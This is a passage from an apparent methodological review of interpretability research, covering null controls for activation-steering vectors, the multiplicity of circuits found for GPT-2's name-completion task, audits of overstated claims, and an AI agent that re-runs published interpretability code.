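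The losses to label-shuffled directions are the hardest to interpret, because a good vector may lose to near-copies of itself, as in Luo and colleagues' experiment. Without the cosines between the shuffled and original vectors, we can't tell whether the 53.1% for Llama 3.1 reflects poor vectors or an insensitive test. The KL comparison has a smaller problem, which is that 18% of the attempts to match the disturbance in Mistral failed.

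None of these controls tests whether a vector's name matches its effect. That needs a separate comparison, as the Kantian vector that worked like a utilitarian one shows. Raj did measure how much steering one behaviour shifted the others. The average shift was 0.036 at the depth where it was largest, and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths. Those tests used a fixed steering strength, so the results are only roughly comparable with the 0.124 average gain.

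Whether a result survived also depended on which further test Raj ran. At the operating points chosen under the 3-point budget, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by an average of 10.2 points. However, the test had only 64 questions, and the drop was clear in just 14 of 56 cases. When Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, or the reverse, 14 of 16 effects had the right sign and 9 were clearly different from zero.

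Free-text results varied by behaviour. The sycophancy grade rose from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. For refusal, the grades in the same order were 2.25, 2.62 and 2.51, so adding the vector did not increase refusals. The hallucination vectors raised the free-text grade with both negative and positive steering, but they worked as intended in seven of eight multiple-choice tests on a separate set of questions about common misconceptions.

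These results cover one steering method in four small models, all old by late-2026 standards. The behaviours came from datasets that earlier researchers had already used to demonstrate CAA. The results therefore suggest that standard CAA effects usually replicate, but not that typical published steering vectors would replicate as often.

### A control that never entered the analysis

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compares how much steering a model needs in ordinary chat and in an agent setting, where it uses tools over several turns. The vectors either induced refusals or suppressed them. For eight combinations of model and vector, Pinto plotted the effect against the steering coefficient and estimated the coefficient at the curve's midpoint. In Llama 3.1 8B, the midpoint was 4.8 in chat and 5.9 in the agent setting. For suppressing refusals in Qwen2.5 7B, it was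 17.0 in chat and 6.2 in the agent setting.

The design included at least five norm-matched random directions per combination. Pinto audited the analysis and found that these had been used to screen the results, but that the code had never subtracted their effect from the curves. After the average random effect was subtracted, five of the eight results were unchanged in sign and in whether they could be distinguished from zero. Two of the other three changed sign, but both had been indistinguishable from zero before the subtraction. The third, for suppressing refusals in OLMo 2 7B, moved further from zero (−5.5 to −8.3).

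No clear difference reversed, which is reassuring. But the outcome depended on how Pinto summarised the random directions. When the analysis subtracted the largest random effect instead of the average, the OLMo result could no longer be estimated, and one of the unclear results became clearly positive. Pinto rejects the largest of the five random effects as an estimate because it is biased upwards. More draws would have made the average more precise and shown the whole null distribution.

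Varying the coefficient undermined an earlier conclusion more than the random directions did. In a previous paper, Pinto described each model by the ratio of the steering effect in the agent setting to the effect in chat, measured at one coefficient. A ratio above 1 meant that the agent setting amplified steering, and a ratio below 1 meant that it weakened steering. Across a full range of coefficients, the ratio was above 1 at some coefficients and below 1 at others for all five combinations that Pinto could score. For inducing refusals in Qwen2.5 7B, it went from 10.05 to 0.84. A label such as "amplifier" therefore depended on the chosen coefficient as much as on the model. Random directions would not have revealed this, because the steering effects were real.

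In the same project, one measure perfectly ranked the midpoint shifts of the first four models, and still did when a fifth was added. Before testing Gemma 3 12B, Pinto registered a prediction that the model's shift would be positive and, after rescaling, the highest of the six. The shift was clearly negative. With five models, an arbitrary measure has a 1 in 120 chance of ranking them perfectly, and trying several measures raises the chance that at least one will.

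### Thousands of ways to find one circuit

Researchers can also disagree because they analyse the same behaviour differently, as the 70 brain-imaging teams did. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured this for the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. The study crossed seven search objectives with several ablation methods, kinds of corrupted prompt, metrics, size thresholds, prompt formats and random samples of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. One search objective crashed on the task, which left 15,840 combinations.

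Mahale's practical concern was the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. A circuit is poor evidence for this documentation if two competent analysts would describe it differently, so a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers contained most of it and how large it was, such as "early layers, distributed".

Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit that met the threshold. If N is their number and n is the number that gave a particular statement, then the chance that two randomly chosen combinations disagree is

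flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1)), summed over all statements

The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the combinations, was that the circuit is large and mainly in the early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that the circuit is small and mainly in the late layers.

Part of this disagreement is about size, which is one of the two things the statement reports. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Size also distorts the comparison with random circuits. When all sizes were pooled, random circuits with the same mix of sizes had a flip rate of 67.7%, and the discovered circuits looked less stable than the random ones. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the discovered circuits looked more stable, with a flip rate of 27.5% compared with 42.3% for random circuits. The table gives some of the sizes behind those averages.

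| Connections | Combinations | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

A random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every attention head and MLP in the model, so it always yields the same statement, and this stability is not evidence about mechanisms. Discovered circuits with 5,000 or more connections also all yield the same statement, which lowers their average flip rate to 27.5%. Discovered circuits do carry information, but below that size, about 45% of equal-sized pairs still lead to different statements, compared with about 70% for random circuits.

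Holding the metric fixed reduced the overall flip rate more than fixing any other choice, but only to 59.4%. Holding the sample of prompts fixed left it at 73.1%. A researcher who repeats the search on new prompts with the same settings would therefore miss almost all of this disagreement.

Mahale gave every combination of settings equal weight, but researchers favour some settings over others, so the 73.2% is not the chance that two real research teams would disagree. The threshold rule removed 78% of the combinations that used one metric and almost none that used another, so about half of the surviving circuits came from a single metric. The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale registered a smaller version for Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared.

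### Different circuits or different mechanisms?

Disagreement between circuits matters less if they all carry out the same computation. Makou and colleagues had already argued that they might, because the 75 circuits differed in structure but worked on one another's tokens. They also ran a smaller version of the experiment on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to choose "is" or "are" despite a distracting noun. The circuits differed there too, and the connections that most of them shared again recovered nearly all of their accuracy. On the copying task, their transfer test could have missed a circuit's advantage on the tokens it came from if that advantage was smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points.

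Mahale cites this work and replies that the name-completion circuits do not behave alike. The circuits got similar numbers of sentences right, but on average two circuits were both right or both wrong on only 60% of sentences. This is barely more agreement than chance would produce, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

This reply is weaker than it looks, because many of Mahale's circuits hardly perform the task. Their average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size. If a circuit counts as right whenever it prefers the correct one of two names, 51% is close to chance. Two circuits near chance will make unrelated errors, so those errors don't show that the model has two mechanisms. At 95% accuracy, there are few errors left to compare.

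The two studies probably differ partly because they used different search methods. Mahale's searches scored connections with gradient-based approximations. Makou and colleagues avoided these because ranking connections separately can produce disconnected pieces that don't form a working circuit. In their models above 160 million parameters, circuits from one gradient-based method recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy on the copying task. Circuits of the same size recovered 79–99% when the search removed connections one by one and checked the output each time.

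Mahale's measure of structural overlap has a similar problem. The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04. But if a circuit of 10 connections lies entirely inside one of 10,000, their Jaccard index is only 0.001, even though they don't contradict each other.

The two findings are compatible. Makou and colleagues varied the input tokens and kept the search method fixed, and their circuits mostly worked. Mahale varied nearly everything and kept many circuits that a careful researcher would reject for poor performance. A useful next test would restrict Mahale's grid to circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour on new prompts, then check whether those circuits are interchangeable. The 73.2% figure shows that a description of a circuit depends heavily on the analysis, but it does not measure how often working circuits reveal different mechanisms.

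### What papers say about their own evidence

The other evidence comes from audits, which examine papers instead of repeating their experiments. Lin and Liu chose ten prominent papers to illustrate different methods, and a single coder read them. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions the claim needed. Three more did so in part. None reported a test that could have refuted one of its assumptions, although three examined how sensitive their results were.

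For a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers. They found no section on causal assumptions in any of them, but they had only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract would rarely mention such a section. Either 19 or 26 of the papers used a score in place of an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The coders often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions even partially (kappa = 0.26). The full reading of ten papers is more informative about missing assumptions, but those papers were chosen deliberately, so they can't show how common the problem is.

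Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026 and used their three levels of evidence to check whether the method behind each claim supported its wording. A paper that relies on a probe, for example, might say that the model "computes" with the information. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% were worded too strongly. The figure fell to 47.0% when they stopped counting phrases that may only be naming habits, such as "the circuit".

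Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main ratings, and seven language models then rated the same claims using a fixed set of instructions. The share they marked as too strong ranged from 34% to 66%. Claude Opus 4.5 marked 42% as too strong under the fixed instructions, compared with 53.5% when it worked interactively with human oversight. People checked 43 of the claims against the original papers and found that 84% needed no correction. Joshi and colleagues chose the papers to cover the main methods, not at random.

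Even a perfect version of this audit would not measure how often results survive these controls. Joshi and colleagues say that their figure should not be cited as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. One paper they describe claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm, which was more than its method strictly supported, yet several groups have independently replicated its findings. Conversely, a cautiously worded claim can rest on a head that ranked first by luck.

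### What happens when someone runs the code

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, came closest to re-running a set of published papers. They built an AI agent that reads an interpretability project, runs its code, tries to reproduce the results and completes a checklist. They applied it to 30 projects, and human experts completed the same checklist. The agent and the experts agreed on more than 80% of the judgements. The agent found 67 of the 87 failures identified by the experts, plus 51 that the experts missed.

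More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one failure of coherence, such as a conclusion that did not match the results. These figures are weak evidence about published research, because they combine ten projects by human researchers with 20 by AI agents.

The scoring rule also pushes the figures up. Bai and colleagues ran the agent three times and counted a checklist item as failed if it failed in any run, and a project as failed if any of its items did. If there were seven items and the agent wrongly failed each one 5% of the time in each run, with independent errors, 66% of flawless projects would fail (1 − 0.95²¹).

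In the code for a human-written paper on erasing concepts from language models, the agent found no scripts for the reported probing experiments or for the tests of resistance to attack. Another human-written project, on how models track characters' beliefs, contained a notebook file that would not open. These problems prevent other researchers from checking a result, but they do not show that it is wrong. A project can pass every reproducibility check and still report a vector that works no better than its controls, because the checklist did not require a common set of null controls.

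One of the AI-generated projects included a random-ablation control, but the result did not affect its conclusion. The project reported a circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, although ablating that circuit had only 0.73 times the impact of a random ablation. The human expert reviewer noted only that the conclusion lacked justification, while the evaluation agent pointed to the comparison that contradicted it.
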